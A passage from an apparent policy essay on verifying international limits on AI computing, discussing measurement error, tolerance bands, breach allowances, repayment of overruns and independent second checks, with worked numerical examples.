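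Their simulations included biased estimates of the rival's behaviour. They note that a larger bias than they assumed would make this kind of bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. If two governments both overestimate each other's computing by 10 percent, and each matches what it thinks the other did, their computing grows from 100 units to 161 in five rounds, although neither wanted an increase. A tolerance band of 10 percent would prevent this spiral. If the estimates were accurate, though, either government could add almost 10 percent without provoking a response.

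### Where to put the slack

An agreement can include slack in four places, and each suits a different kind of error.

| Place | Error it suits | How a party could exploit it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit, set below the level that would do harm | Systematic error that nobody can remove | Overrun the limit and argue that no harm resulted | Enforce the written limit, whatever the margin behind it |
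| The alarm level | The verifier's random error | Run near the top of the band every month | Running totals, and a narrower band when instruments improve |
| The number of breaches allowed | The party's own errors in predicting its use | Use every permitted breach deliberately | A maximum size for each breach, and repayment |
| The response | Incomplete records and evidence that is hard to interpret | Delay the investigation while the overrun continues | A closer look with a deadline, before any accusation |

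A lower limit restricts every party, including those that measure well. In the yearly example, suppose the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for a party at the limit and wants a 95 percent chance of catching a party at the harmful level. The limit then has to be 9 percent below the harmful level if the errors are independent, and almost 20 percent below it if half the variance is systematic.

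When the slack is in the alarm level, running totals reduce what a party can gain from it. The tolerance band is 16.5 percent of the limit for a single month, but less than 5 percent for the year's total if the errors are independent. If half the variance is systematic, the yearly band is still 12 percent, so a party that knew this could run about 10 percent over the limit and expect to escape detection most years.

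A breach allowance does little damage if the agreement caps both the number and the size of breaches. With a monthly limit of 100 units, allowing two months at up to 120 would add at most 40 units to the yearly budget of 1,200, about 3 percent. If the party then has to use 40 units less the following year, the allowance only lets it do some of its computing earlier.

The parties can also require repayment of an excess instead of making an accusation. Some cartels made a firm that had exceeded its sales quota compensate the others, which avoided a price war. An agreement on computing could copy the Kyoto Protocol and deduct 1.3 units from a party's next budget for every unit of measured excess. A party that overran by 120 units would lose about 156. An honest party exactly at its limit would lose about 18 units a year, or 1.5 percent of its budget, because of random error. Crediting low readings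 at the same rate would cancel this loss on average.

Requiring a party to offset an overrun by using less computing the next year is unfair when meters have systematic error. An honest party whose meter read 7 percent too high would have to give up about 110 units every year, while a party whose meter read 7 percent too low could overrun by that much without penalty. This requirement is also unsuitable for a ban on large training runs, because using less computing the next year does not remove a model that already exists.

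The best way to handle systematic error is to investigate further before accusing anyone, provided that the second check does not share the first one's bias. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Security features in the chips might eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but they have unsolved technical problems. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their effectiveness is hard to predict.

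Suppose half the variance in the yearly example is systematic, and the verifier lowers the first alarm level to 1,274. This catches the overrun 70 percent of the time but flags an honest party at the limit one year in five. Suppose also that an independent second check confirms 90 percent of real overruns and 10 percent of false alarms. With both checks, the verifier catches 63 percent of overruns and accuses an honest party 2 percent of the time, compared with 39 and 5 percent using the meter alone at the original alarm level. The drawback is that honest parties face more investigations.

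O'Neill gives another reason to investigate before accusing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is cheating, then gets evidence that is ten times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. The probability of cheating rises to 81 percent. With a better verification system, the evidence might be twenty times as likely if the rival is cheating, but the rival would also be less likely to cheat. If the initial probability was therefore 5 percent, the evidence raises it to only 51 percent. The better system deters cheating more effectively, but leaves the government less sure whether the rival is cheating when such evidence appears. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification that produced as little ambiguity as possible, which O'Neill considers the wrong standard.
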